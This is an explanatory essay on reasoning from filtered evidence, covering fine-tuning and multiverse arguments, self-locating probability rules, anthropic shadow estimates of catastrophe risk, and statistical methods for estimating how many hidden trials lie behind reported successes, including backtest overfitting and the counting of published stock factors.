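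A reported success can be good evidence of many trials even if the filter lets few successes through. Suppose a pair of dice was rolled either once or 100 times, and you hear of each double six with only a 10% chance, independently of the others. The probability that you hear of at least one is 1/360 with one roll and about 0.24 with 100, a Bayes factor of 87. If you were sure to hear of every double six, the factor would be only 34. The less reliable reports are stronger evidence because each roll is less likely to produce one, just as a rarer kind of success would be stronger evidence.

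The casino employee also misses most double sixes, yet the phone call is no evidence of how many rolls there were. When news leaks out at random, every extra roll gives you another chance to hear about a double six. The employee looks at one roll however many there are, so extra rolls don't make the call more likely. The words "biased" and "random" do not capture this difference. To find out whether a success is evidence about N, you have to work out the likelihoods, meaning how probable your observation would be if there were few trials and how probable if there were many.

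### If every result would have supported the same conclusion

You can catch some errors in these calculations by asking what you would have concluded from a different result. If one possible result raises the probability that many trials were run, at least one other must lower it.

Case G passes this test. If you sleep until morning, you can be practically certain there was only one roll, because with a million rolls somebody would have woken you.

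Hacking's gambler sees a double six and infers that the dice have been rolled many times. If the choice is between one roll and 100, the evidence "some roll was a double six" favours 100 rolls by a factor of 34. But if the dice had shown a three and a four, the gambler could have reasoned from "some roll was a three and a four", which would have favoured 100 rolls by a factor of about 18. The gambler would have inferred a long session from any roll, so seeing the double six gives no reason to infer one.

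Bradley finds the same fault in an argument about quantum mechanics. In the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation, a measurement splits the universe into branches, and each possible result occurs on one of them. In a rival, *stochastic* interpretation, only one result occurs, and chance determines which. Suppose a measurement has two equally likely results, "up" and "down", and you see "up". On Everett's view, a branch with "up" was certain to exist, whereas on the stochastic view "up" had a probability of 1/2. Seeing "up" therefore seems to favour Everett's view by a factor of 2.

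But "down" would have favoured Everett by the same factor. As Bradley points out, if this reasoning were sound, people in antiquity could have collected overwhelming evidence for Everett's interpretation just by thinking of it and then watching the weather. The argument leaves out the possibility of finding yourself on the other branch. If you were equally likely to be on either branch, the probability that you would see "up" is 1/2 on both views, so seeing it is no evidence for either view.

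*Existential Bias* also treats how observers came by their evidence as the right question, but it models the process differently from Bradley and arrives at a massive shift of belief toward both a multiverse and Everett's interpretation. Friederich sees no consensus within reach on fine-tuning. Bradley's single urn is a good model if it is reasonable to think that we could have lived in a different universe; otherwise the separate urns are. Philosophers agree on the arithmetic for both arrangements but disagree about which one we are in.

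## What follows when the observer exists only because a trial succeeded?

Jane exists whatever the dice do, so she can work out before her nap how likely she is to wake, then update when she wakes. We never had such a probability to start from. If every universe had turned out lifeless, nobody would have known. Philosophers disagree about how probable it was, before any evidence, that a given person would exist.

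One might conclude that our existence is no evidence at all. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2003 that we could not have discovered a universe with the wrong constants for life, so discovering one with the right constants should not change anyone's mind. He took the same view of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. Bradley finds this highly implausible, and it is hard to disagree. A prisoner whom every marksman misses has good reason to suspect blanks, even though a dead prisoner could not have suspected anything. (Sober later changed his mind.)

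Most philosophers in the debate therefore set aside their knowledge that anyone exists, and then ask how learning that life exists should change their probabilities. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, call the starting probabilities "ur-priors". Nobody has ever actually held them, since it is hard to make sense of a person who has no view on whether people exist.

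### Could we have existed in another universe?

White compares us to Jane, a sleeper who is woken only if her own partner rolls a double six. With enough universes, some may well contain people indistinguishable from us, but White replies that they would be different people. Their universes' luck did not make our existence more likely, and White sees no mechanism linking the number of universes to our existence.

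Bradley replies that no mechanism is necessary, as long as the conditions for our existence, whatever they are, could have come about in more than one universe. If those conditions are a planet with water and a certain history, another universe could have met them. The same is true if my existence requires the particular matter in my brain, or some simple property that only I have. Each extra universe therefore makes my existence slightly more probable.

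White could resist by arguing that a person could not have come from a different universe, extending the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a person could not have come from different parents. White does not endorse this extension, and Bradley finds it implausible. Even if I had to have my actual parents, they and their ancestors might have lived in another universe.

Goff has a different objection. Infinitely many people might have existed, so the probability that any finite collection of universes contains me in particular is 1/∞, however large the collection. For constants of nature, one can limit the calculation to the range of values that physicists know how to assess, but Goff sees no natural way to limit the range of possible people.

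Zero probabilities do not always prevent a comparison. One dart has zero probability of hitting an exact point on a board, and so do 100 darts, but a hole at that point is still better evidence of 100 darts than of one. The comparison works because we know how the darts spread over the board. Bradley would need something similar for possible people, and it is not obvious what that could be.

Bradley also argues that White's conclusion fails even if we could have existed only in this universe. In case N (for "necessity"), a million people are each paired with one possible roll of the dice. If somebody rolls the dice once, only the person paired with that roll goes to the laboratory. If somebody rolls them a million times, everyone goes. Each person in the laboratory takes a nap, but wakes only if their roll is a double six. You find yourself in the laboratory, take your nap, and wake.

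Suppose that if there was only one roll, it was equally likely to belong to any of the million people. You had a one-in-a-million chance of going to the laboratory if there was one roll, and were certain to go if there were a million, so being there favours a million rolls by a factor of a million. Waking gives no further evidence about the number of rolls, because your roll had a 1/36 chance of being a double six either way.

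Bradley accepts that, on this picture, the existence of our universe is evidence for many universes, but its having the right constants is not. Friederich points out that White could accept this too, since White was asking whether our universe's fitness for life, not its existence, is evidence for many universes. Case N does support the multiverse, but by an argument that would work just as well if every possible universe permitted life.

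### The trouble with the name α

White began his calculation by naming our universe α and giving "α permits life" a probability of 1/n, however many universes there are. Isaacs and colleagues argue that this number does not follow from the physics. In their example, there are either one or two universes, with labels on the outside that nobody inside can read. Roger lives in Universe One without knowing it and says, "Let α be my universe." The physical chance that Universe One would contain life was 1/n, but Roger cannot tell that α is Universe One, so he cannot simply use that chance as his own probability for "α contains life".

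A second name, β, shows how much a universe's chance of containing life can differ from the probability someone should give to the sentence saying it does. Let β be Universe One if Universe One contains life or is the only universe, and otherwise let β be Universe Two. Suppose there are two universes, each with a 10% chance of life. Whichever universe β is, its chance of life was 10%, but someone who knows only how the name is defined should give "β contains life" a probability of 19%, because the sentence is true if either universe has life.

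Nobody thinks that α works exactly like β. It is unclear what α would have named if Roger had never existed, so it is unclear what probability the sentence should have had. White later regretted using a name in the argument and restated it in the first person. On this version, other rolls matter only if they make it more likely that *I* would observe what I do. That makes the evidence *self-locating*, meaning that it concerns the observer's own place in the world. There are several competing methods for reasoning from such evidence.

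### Three rules

Isaacs and colleagues compare three rules. Each starts from the probabilities of different possible worlds, adjusts them based on what you know about yourself, and rescales them to add up to 1.

- *Compartmentalized conditionalization*: rule out every world in which nobody has your evidence, and leave the others in their original proportions.
- *Self-indication*: multiply the probability of each world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence.
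- *Self-sampling*: multiply the probability of each world by the proportion of its observers who have your evidence. A world with no observers gets zero.

Suppose there are three equally probable worlds. World 1 contains one person in a black room, World 2 contains one person in a white room, and World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out World 2. Compartmentalized conditionalization gives Worlds 1 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each. Self-indication gives them 1/3 and 2/3, because World 3 has twice as many people in your position. Self-sampling gives them 3/5 and 2/5, because everyone in World 1 is in your position but only two thirds of the people in World 3 are.

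To apply the rules to fine-tuning, Isaacs and colleagues suppose that there is either one universe, with probability 2/3, or four, with probability 1/3. Each universe is a single room that can hold one observer and is equally likely to be black, white, red or green. You are in a black room, which stands in for all the ordinary details of your life. The table compares a version in which every universe has an observer with a version in which each universe has only a 1 in 10 chance of having one.

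| Rule | Bayes factor for four universes, life certain | Bayes factor for four universes, life 1 in 10 | Resulting probability of four universes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 2.7 | 3.85 | 58%, then 66% |
| Self-indication | 4 | 4 | 67% in both |
| Self-sampling | 1 | 3.4 | 33%, then 63% |

When life is rare, all three rules favour four universes. But fine-tuning adds evidence beyond the fact of being alive only under compartmentalized conditionalization and self-sampling. Self-indication favours four universes by a factor equal to the number of universes.

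With n universes and a chance p of life in each, the self-sampling factor is (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, the same as for hearing that at least one roll was a double six. Self-sampling gives zero probability to worlds without observers and otherwise treats you as one of whichever observers there are. In effect, this puts you in the position of a Jane who is woken if any player rolls a double six.

White anticipated something like self-indication and objected that it would support many universes even if life needed no fine-tuning. The table shows that it would. White also thought that stricter fine-tuning would weaken the support, since it leaves fewer living beings in a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues explain that this is a mistake, because stricter fine-tuning reduces the expected number of living beings in a single universe by the same proportion.

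All of the rules are uncomfortable to accept. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads, one of three people sees a red light and the other two see green, while on tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, tails ought to become twice as probable as heads. But compartmentalized conditionalization, for example, leaves the odds even, because somebody sees red in either case.

Self-indication favours a trillion independent universes over one by a factor of a trillion, on no more evidence than that you exist.

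Self-sampling leads to the *doomsday argument*. Suppose a device has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity in 2200, and that otherwise people will spread through space for a billion years. You are alive now in either case, but you are a far larger share of everyone who ever lives if the device goes off. Under self-sampling, you should therefore be nearly certain that it will. The rule also requires deciding who counts as an observer, and its results can change depending on whether ants or supercomputers do.

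### The library and the lottery

Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible 410-page book in a certain format, well over 10^4000 books and far too many for one universe. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that there is either one universe or 10^100, and they give the larger number a prior probability of one in a million. They then suppose that you read one of the library's random-looking books.

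If you treat your evidence as "somebody reads a book with exactly this text", that evidence is nearly 10^100 times as probable with 10^100 universes as with one. The probability that there is only one universe falls to about 1 in 10^94. A history of the Napoleonic wars or a close look at a sandwich would have much the same effect, because the exact details are so unlikely to occur in any single universe. Evidence for fewer universes hardly ever turns up, because you can see that there are brown horses but cannot see that there are no blue horses anywhere.

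Simpson's lottery example supports the opposite conclusion, that a combination someone picks out after the draw is no evidence of how many draws there were. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, any given combination has about a 1 in 14 million chance. Suppose you watch one draw and write down the result. That combination is nearly 1,000 times as likely to come up at some point in 1,000 draws as in one. But you chose it because you had just seen it, and you could have made the same calculation with any other result. If you had written it down beforehand, and a friend had promised to tell you if it ever came up, a call from the friend would be good evidence of many draws.

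The library reader also picked out the text after seeing it. The book looks like evidence about the number of universes because the evidence is stated as "somebody read this book". If you were going to read one book in any case, the probability that it would be this one does not depend on the number of universes, just as the numbers in the draw you watched do not depend on the number of other draws. If the evidence is instead "*I* read this book", the text makes no difference under self-indication or self-sampling. It still makes a difference under compartmentalized conditionalization, which is another good reason to distrust that rule.

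Life resembles the lottery combination in that we picked it out after the fact. But you would have seen the lottery result whatever numbers came up, whereas nobody would have observed the constants of a lifeless universe. Self-sampling therefore treats the existence of an observer as evidence about the number of trials, since there might have been no observer. It gives no weight to the details of what you observe, because any observer would have seen some details or other.

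### What any rule would have to give up

There might be a better rule that nobody has thought of, under which fine-tuning does not support many universes. Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that restrict what such a rule could be like. Both rest on four conditions:

- Each universe gets its features by chance, with the same probabilities and independently of the others, however many there are.
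- Universes that are exact duplicates give their inhabitants the same evidence.
- If two worlds match in the evidence available in their inhabited universes, learning that evidence does not favour either world over the other.
- The observer is certain that there is at least one observer.

Given these conditions, the first theorem shows that the observer's evidence favours n universes over one whenever n is less than 1/p, where p is the chance that a single universe contains life. If that chance is one in a million, the evidence favours any multiverse of fewer than a million universes over a single universe.

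An example with one or two universes, each with a 1 in 10 chance of life, shows the idea behind the proof. The probability that exactly one universe has life is 0.1 if there is one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two. If exactly one has life, its inhabitants cannot tell from what they see whether there is also an empty one. The odds of two universes over one must therefore rise by a factor of at least 1.8, whichever rule the inhabitants use.

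The second theorem removes the limit on n but adds the condition that, if every universe had life, our evidence would not favour a single universe. Isaacs and colleagues are less sure of this condition, and it can fail under self-sampling. If our universe seemed thinly populated for an inhabited universe, that would be evidence under self-sampling for a single universe.

The other conditions are open to doubt too. For example, someone might give some probability to a God who does not care how many universes there are but ensures that at least one contains life. A lone universe would then be more likely to have life than a given member of a large multiverse, which violates the first condition. The theorems also show only that the evidence raises the probability of many universes relative to one, so a multiverse that was improbable enough to begin with would remain improbable.

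### This universe as background knowledge

White's defenders can accept the theorems but object that the theorems address the wrong question. Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust argued in 2007 that White treated our universe's existence as background knowledge, and was right to do so when assessing a fine-tuning argument. On that view, the question is whether our universe's fitness for life adds any evidence once we know that the universe exists.

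Boyce develops this defence in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, with an example about two rooms. Each room exists only if its own fair coin lands heads. Una sleeps in Room 1 if it exists, and Dua sleeps in Room 2 if it exists. Somebody rolls a pair of dice for each sleeper and wakes her only on a double six. One of the two, called "Jane", wakes but cannot tell whether she is Una or Dua, so she does not know whether "this room" means Room 1 or Room 2. Boyce works out the probability of what a sentence would mean for each observer who might be using it, and then averages those probabilities.

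Initially, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. It rises to 1/2 once Jane takes into account that this room exists, because whichever room she is in, the other room's existence depends on one coin toss. Learning that she is awake leaves the probability at 1/2, since the dice that woke her don't affect whether the other room exists. If this room is analogous to our universe and the double six to fine-tuning, then our universe's existence supports a multiverse, but its fine-tuning does not. This version of the method gives every possible observer equal weight and amounts to a generalization of self-indication.

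Boyce also tries weights based on self-sampling and on compartmentalized conditionalization. With all of Jane's evidence, both give 71/143, or just under 50%. If sleepers were certain to wake, both would give 1/3. Boyce concludes that under these two rules, being one particular observer is, if anything, evidence against many universes, and that fine-tuning can only weaken this effect.

The same figures can support the other side. One third is also the probability of two rooms for somebody who knows only that there is at least one. For that person, the need for a double six raises the probability to about 1/2, as a defender of the fine-tuning argument would want. But Jane already reaches 1/2 on learning that *this* room exists, so the need for a double six barely changes her probability. The disagreement is therefore about what one should already know before considering fine-tuning, and I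 don't see how the calculation could settle that.

Goff supports White with an example that removes a weakness of the nap stories, in which Jane already exists when the dice roll. In this one, Jane was conceived through IVF and discovers that her mother's doctor, during a breakdown, rolled a pair of dice once and fertilized the egg only because they came up double six. Goff says she should not infer that many other doctors did the same, because their rolls made no difference to this one. If the doctor might instead have rolled again and again for the same egg, Jane could reasonably infer many rolls. But that would correspond to one universe having many attempts at its constants, not to many universes.

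In eternal inflation, the egg corresponds to the region of space that became our universe, where random processes could have produced physics unsuited to life.

Jane could still learn something about other doctors from her discovery. If 100 doctors instead of one had each let a dice roll decide one conception, a randomly chosen person would be about 100 times as likely to exist because of such a roll. Under self-sampling, her discovery is therefore evidence that more doctors did this. But the factor would be the same if the doctors had required only an even number, so the improbability of a double six adds no support. As in case N, the support comes from being in the experiment at all.

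*The Fine-Tuning Argument*, by the mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman, objects that the inference to many universes works only if we treat any universe with the same properties as ours as *our* universe, which Landsman considers unwarranted. The three rules require slightly less, only that observers who cannot tell which universe they are in take account of all the places they might be. Landsman would probably reject that too, since he agrees with the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki that what hypothetical observers with different data might see is irrelevant.

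### Planets and ancestors

Urns and dice may be too unlike universes to settle the matter, so Friederich looks for closer comparisons. One is with Earth, which is the right size and distance from the sun for life. Few people find this mysterious, because there are so many planets that some were bound to be suitable, and we could only have found ourselves on one that was. If that reasoning is sound for planets, it seems it should be sound for universes.

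Friederich answers that we already know from astronomy that other planets exist, so nobody argues about whether to infer them from Earth's habitability. If we had never observed any, a critic could object that other planets would not make *this* planet any more likely to be habitable, and that inferring them from Earth's good fortune was the inverse gambler's fallacy. The critic could treat Earth's suitability as luck.

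The same is true of our ancestors. Over the past 500 million years, every one of them survived long enough to reproduce, against terrible odds. Natural selection explains why organisms in general are well adapted, but not why our own line never failed. We can say that our ancestors were lucky, or that we picked them out *because* they had descendants, which many of their siblings did not. The choice makes little difference to biology, because everyone has independent reasons to believe the siblings existed.

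These comparisons are therefore persuasive because they rely on evidence that we do not have about universes. Friederich suggests that accepted standards of rationality may not determine whether the inference to many universes is a fallacy. Independent evidence of other universes would make the question much less pressing. If other universes had collided with ours, for instance, they might have left detectable traces.

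### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A similar problem affects estimates of natural risks. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record leads us to underestimate the frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions that could destroy all observers. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories in which a catastrophe left no one alive to look back.

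The simplest model in *Anthropic Shadow* considers one past period. Let c be the probability of a catastrophe in that period, and s the probability that humans survive one. Among histories with survivors, the proportion that include a catastrophe is

cs / (1 − c + cs).

If the chance of a catastrophe (c) and the chance of surviving one (s) are both 10%, the chance that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is about 1.1%. Survivors who took that figure for the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of about nine. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, survivors will never find one in their past, whatever the true rate.

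Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. A long record of survival is also a reason to think that deadly catastrophes are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so, given a long enough record, the observed rate is a good estimate of the true rate.

To illustrate the cancellation with invented numbers, suppose life has lasted 100 periods with one eruption, life had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and the chance of an eruption per period is either 10% or 1%. The probability of life lasting 100 periods is 0.008% at the higher rate and 40% at the lower, so survival favours the lower rate by a factor of about 5,000. Given survival, the probability of a record with exactly one eruption is 37% at the higher rate and 9% at the lower, which favours the higher rate by a factor of 4. Together they favour the lower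 rate by a factor of about 1,250. Seeing one head in 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads is either 10% or 1% would favour the lower chance by the same factor.

Thomas also uses the fishing net analogy in a new way. The wide holes in a net are normally no evidence about whether a pond has small fish. But if someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the wide holes are evidence that it has no small ones. Likewise, our being here to read the record limits what the record can contain, but it is also evidence about the risks.

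*Against Anthropic Shadow* could make the shadow argument work only by adding two assumptions that the original paper does not state, one of which is that a very large number of planets have observers. Suppose there are a million planets like the one in the example, and observers appear only on those where life lasts 100 periods. About 80 planets would have observers at the higher eruption rate and about 405,000 at the lower. Because there would be observers at either rate, under self-sampling survival is no longer evidence about the rate. Only the share of observers who see one eruption matters, and this is 37% at the higher rate and 9% at the lower, which favours the higher rate by a factor of 4. Under self-indication, the number of such observers matters. There are about 30 at the higher rate and 37,000 at the lower, so the factor of 1,250 in favour of the lower rate is unchanged.

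Self-sampling would let us disregard our survival only if there were enough planets to make observers likely despite the danger, and the number required depends on how great the danger is. In a 2005 passage that Thomas quotes, Max Tegmark and Bostrom claimed that if observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise, Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every 1,000 years. If catastrophes struck at random at that rate, a planet would have about a 1 in 10^2,000,000 chance of lasting long enough. Observers would then be likely only if there were something like 10^2,000,000 planets.

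## How many trials does a reported result point to, and how precisely?

An investor reading a fund's record would have existed whatever the fund did, and so would someone who hears about a double six. The puzzles about observers therefore don't apply to them, and estimating N is an ordinary statistical problem. The dice examples compared only two values of N, 1 roll and 100. An estimate needs the likelihood of every possible N, and the formula for that likelihood depends on the filter.

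### The likelihood of N under five filters

In the table, p is the success rate and k is the number of successes shown. For trials with scores, F(x) is the probability that a single trial scores below x, and f(x) is the probability density at x.

| What the observer sees | Likelihood of N | As N grows, it |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, picked at random, which succeeded | p | stays the same |
| News that at least one trial succeeded | 1 − (1 − p)^N | rises toward 1 |
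| The last trial of a series that stopped at the first success | p(1 − p)^(N − 1) | falls |
| All k successes and no failures | [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(N − k) | peaks near k/p |
| Only the best score, x | N F(x)^(N − 1) f(x) | peaks near 1/(1 − F(x)) |

A trial picked at random succeeds with probability p however many others there are, so the first formula doesn't contain N.

The second formula is the one already used for at least one double six. Its likelihood never falls as N grows, so the report sets no upper limit on N, and any limit has to come from the prior. For a double six, the likelihood is 0.996 at 200 rolls and practically 1 at a million, so the report hardly favours either number over the other. Someone who began by thinking every number from one to a million equally likely would still expect about half a million rolls after hearing that at least one double six came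 up.

A series that stops at the first success has N − 1 failures and then a success, which gives the third formula. Strictly, this formula is a prior rather than a likelihood, because McGrath's sleeper could have worked it out from the stopping rule before she fell asleep. With dice, the most probable length is one roll, half of all series end within 25 rolls, and 95% end within 107.

When the filter shows every success and hides every failure, the fourth formula multiplies the probability of one particular arrangement of k successes among N trials by the number of such arrangements. Going from N − 1 trials to N multiplies the result by N(1 − p)/(N − k), which is greater than 1 as long as N is below k/p. The likelihood therefore rises until N is about k/p and then falls. For three successes at a success rate of 0.05, the estimate is about 60 trials. This estimate is right on average if p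 really is 0.05, as *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) notes, but it is imprecise with only three successes. A 95% interval runs from 14 to 172 trials. It excludes any N for which the probability of three or more successes, or of three or fewer, is below 2.5%.

### Only the best score

Fund companies and people who post videos of their throws often show one result because it was the best of N trials. A given trial scores x with density f(x), and the other N − 1 all score lower with probability F(x)^(N − 1). Any of the N trials could have been the best, so the likelihood of N given a best score of x is N F(x)^(N − 1) f(x).

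The density f(x) does not depend on N, so it doesn't affect where the peak is. Taking logarithms of the rest and setting the derivative to zero gives

N = −1 / ln F(x),

which for a high score is close to 1/(1 − F(x)). If one trial in 1,000 would score as high as x, the estimate is about 1,000 trials.

If scores follow a normal distribution and the best is 3 standard deviations above the mean, a single trial scores below that with probability 0.99865, and the estimate is about 740 trials. The 95% interval runs from about 19 trials to about 2,700. With fewer than 19 trials, the chance of a best score this high would be 1 in 40 or less, as would the chance of nothing scoring higher with more than about 2,700. The likelihood is also very flat around its peak at 740, falling only to 82% of the maximum at 370 trials and 74% at 1,480.

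A more extreme score would not narrow this interval in relative terms. For any high score from a known distribution, the top of the interval is about 146 times the bottom, because a single maximum leaves the same relative uncertainty about N whatever its value.

The observer also has to know the distribution of scores. If true skill is one standard deviation higher than assumed, the same score is only 2 standard deviations above the trials' mean, and the estimate falls from 740 to about 43, with an interval from 2 to 160. The shape matters as well. If extreme scores are more common than under a normal curve, as in a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the estimate for a score 3 standard deviations above the mean is about 170. An observer who sees only the best score cannot use it to check any of these assumptions.

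### Many weak trials or a few strong ones

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the kind available would determine it. When the success rate p is unknown, a count of successes does not identify the number of trials N. Three successes are the expected result of 60 trials at a success rate of 5%, but they are certain in three trials at a success rate of 100%. Choosing the values of N and p that make the count most probable would therefore always lead to the conclusion that no failures were hidden.

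Suppose you rule out such high success rates and know that successes are rare. This doesn't separate N from p either:

| Trials | Success rate | Expected successes | Probability of exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 3 | 0.230 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.225 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 3 | 0.224 |

The counts can hardly distinguish 60 trials from 6,000. As p shrinks with the product Np held at a fixed value μ, the binomial formula approaches

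e^(−μ) μ^k / k!,

the Poisson distribution, which contains μ but neither N nor p separately. The same happens with news that at least one trial succeeded, whose probability approaches 1 − e^(−μ). For rare successes, then, successes alone can identify only the product of N and p.

Repeating the whole series helps in principle. If N and p stay the same each time, the number of successes has a mean of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p), so comparing the two gives p, and then N. But when p is small, the mean and variance are nearly equal, and the estimate depends on the tiny difference between them. Suppose five repetitions produce 15 successes in total. If the counts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the estimate is 9 trials per series. If they are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 6, it is 45, and if they are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6, it is −9. The method is known to produce unstable and negative estimates like these when p is unknown.

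Statisticians have worked on this problem since R. A. Fisher wrote about it in 1941. It arises in counting fluorescent markers under a microscope when each marker lights up only some of the time (*Posterior analysis of n in the binomial (n,p) problem*, 2018), and in reconstructing missing totals in tables of diagnostic test results (*Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables*, 2026). The 2026 paper notes that the problem is especially hard with a single observation. The usual remedy is to put a prior on both N and p.

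A prior makes the estimate stable, but with only one count, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. In Adrian Raftery's well-known 1988 version, N has a Poisson prior with mean μ. The number of successes then follows a Poisson distribution with mean μp, so a single count gives an observer information only about that product. Whether the observer attributes the product to many trials or a high success rate depends entirely on their prior beliefs.

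### Discounting a result for the number of tries

Someone who does know N can reverse this reasoning to estimate how good the best result would be by luck alone. If N independent scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best score averages about 1.5 for 10 tries, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. A score of 3 would therefore be remarkable from a single try but below average as the best of 1,000.

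The benchmark rises slowly with the number of trials, N, so a rough idea of N can be enough to discount a result, even though the result itself is a poor guide to N. Assuming 1,000 trials instead of 100 moves the benchmark by only 0.7, but raising the best score from 3 to 3.5 multiplies the estimated number of trials by almost six, from 740 to about 4,300.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, apply this correction to investment strategies. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Analysts can now test millions of strategies on past prices, and Bailey and López de Prado point out that both researchers and investors tend to report only the positive outcomes. Their method replaces the usual benchmark of zero with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected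 to show:

SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies tried, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding score on the standard normal curve, e is about 2.718, and γ is about 0.577. The expression in square brackets approximates the average best of N standard normal scores. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

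DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + (g₄ − 1) SR²/4)],

where SR is the observed ratio, T is the number of returns, and g₃ and g₄ are their skewness and kurtosis. The last two terms correct for returns that are lopsided or prone to extremes. Roughly, the result is the probability that a strategy no better than the benchmark would have shown a lower Sharpe ratio than the one observed. A value near 1 is therefore good news.

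Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 per month over five years, with normally distributed returns. Suppose too that the Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies have a standard deviation of about 0.13, roughly what chance produces over 60 months. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 99% if this was the only strategy anybody tried, 77% if it was the best of 10, and 42% if it was the best of 100.

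The N in the formula is the number of effectively independent tries. A hundred slight variations on one trading rule might count as only a few. The analyst who ran the tests can work out N from the records, but an investor reading a brochure usually cannot. The investor can instead ask how many tries would make the result unimpressive. In this example, the observed ratio equals the best ratio expected from about 57 worthless strategies. If the firm could easily have tested that many, the brochure is weak evidence of skill.

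### Counting the tests behind published stock factors

Finance researchers have published hundreds of *factors*, variables such as company size that help explain why some stocks earn higher average returns than others. Nobody knows how many factors researchers tried and abandoned. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, tried to estimate the total from the published ones.

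Harvey and colleagues collected 316 factors from 313 papers and recorded the *t-statistic* of each, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a factor has no real effect, its t-statistic behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so it lies more than 1.96 from zero, the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of the time. They ignored the sign of each t-statistic, because an investor can reverse a losing strategy. They also assumed that factors just above the threshold are harder to publish than stronger ones, so their first estimate used only the 238 factors with t-statistics above 2.57, assuming that none in that range were missing.

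To get from 238 to a total, they needed the proportion of all tests with t-statistics above 2.57. They assumed that the t-statistics of all factors, published or not, follow an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and falls steadily. The part of an exponential curve beyond any cutoff has the same shape as the whole curve, so the average amount by which the visible t-statistics exceed 2.57 estimates the average of all t-statistics. That estimate was 2.07. An exponential distribution with this average has about 28.9% of its values above 2.57, and dividing 238 by 0.289 gives an estimated total of 824 tests.

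This is the k/p estimate again, but with p estimated from the sizes of the visible successes. The number of successes identifies only the product Np, but their sizes provide information about p, which makes it possible to estimate N. This requires assuming that the curve fitted above 2.57 also holds below it, where most of the results are missing.

Harvey and colleagues estimate that 824 factors were tried, of which 316 were published or circulated, so 508, or 62%, are missing. They give the missing share as 71%, but that is the share of all factors tried that have t-statistics below 2.57, and it includes 78 of the 316 published or circulated factors.

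Their second model distinguishes factors with no real effect from those with one. It assumes that a certain proportion have an average return of zero and that the returns of the others follow an exponential distribution. It also lets the returns of different factors move together, since related factors tend to do well or badly at the same time. For each assumed correlation, Harvey and colleagues searched for the number of tests and the proportion of false factors that best reproduced the number of significant results and three percentiles of their t-statistics. Different assumptions gave very different totals:

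| Model | Further assumptions | Estimated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Uses every t-statistic above 1.96 | 713 |
| Exponential | Uses only those above 2.57 | 824 |
| Exponential | Half of those between 1.96 and 2.57 are missing | 971 |
| True and false factors | Half of those between are missing, correlation 0 | 1,297 |
| True and false factors | Half of those between are missing, correlation 0.2 | 1,378 |
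| True and false factors | Half of those between are missing, correlation 0.8 | 3,110 |
| True and false factors | Two thirds of those between are missing, correlation 0.8 | 5,392 |

Harvey and colleagues considered a correlation of about 0.2 the most realistic because it fitted best and because a separate database of more than 400 factors showed an average correlation of 0.15. That makes the largest totals in the table unlikely, but 713 and 1,378 are both still reasonable estimates from much the same published results.

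Ordinary sampling error explains little of this disagreement. When Harvey and colleagues repeated the calculation behind the figure of 824 on resampled t-statistics, the median estimate was 817, and 80% of the estimates fell between 731 and 947. That range describes the uncertainty if the exponential curve is right and the sample includes every factor with a t-statistic above 2.57. If the sample includes only half of them, the median estimate is 1,646.

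The estimates were mainly meant to decide how high a t-statistic a new factor should need, and the uncertainty about N matters much less for that decision. The Bonferroni correction, a strict rule that divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, requires a t-statistic of 4.01 for 817 tests and 4.17 for 1,646. Harvey and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 3.0 for new factors and argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

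### What the published results cannot distinguish

The economist Andrew Chen, of the Federal Reserve Board, has challenged both the threshold and the claim that most findings are false. In *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2018), he took Harvey and colleagues' preferred model, in which 44% of all factors tried have no real effect, and changed only that proportion, setting it to zero. The two versions predict almost the same distribution of t-statistics above 2.57. They differ greatly below it, but hardly anyone publishes results there.

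This is because hundreds of failed trials can have almost no effect on the published results. If 44% of 1,378 factors are false, as in the model, then about 612 are false. Only about 1% of those, or six, would have t-statistics beyond 2.57 by luck. If none of the 612 had ever been tested, the published record would have about six fewer factors out of more than 200.

Chen then fitted a similar model to 183 published predictors of stock returns and resampled the data to measure the precision of the estimates. The estimated proportion of false factors among all those tried ranged from 0% to 70%, with 90% confidence. The threshold needed to keep false factors to 5% of discoveries ranged from 0 to 3.0, so the data did not show whether the usual threshold was too low or too high.

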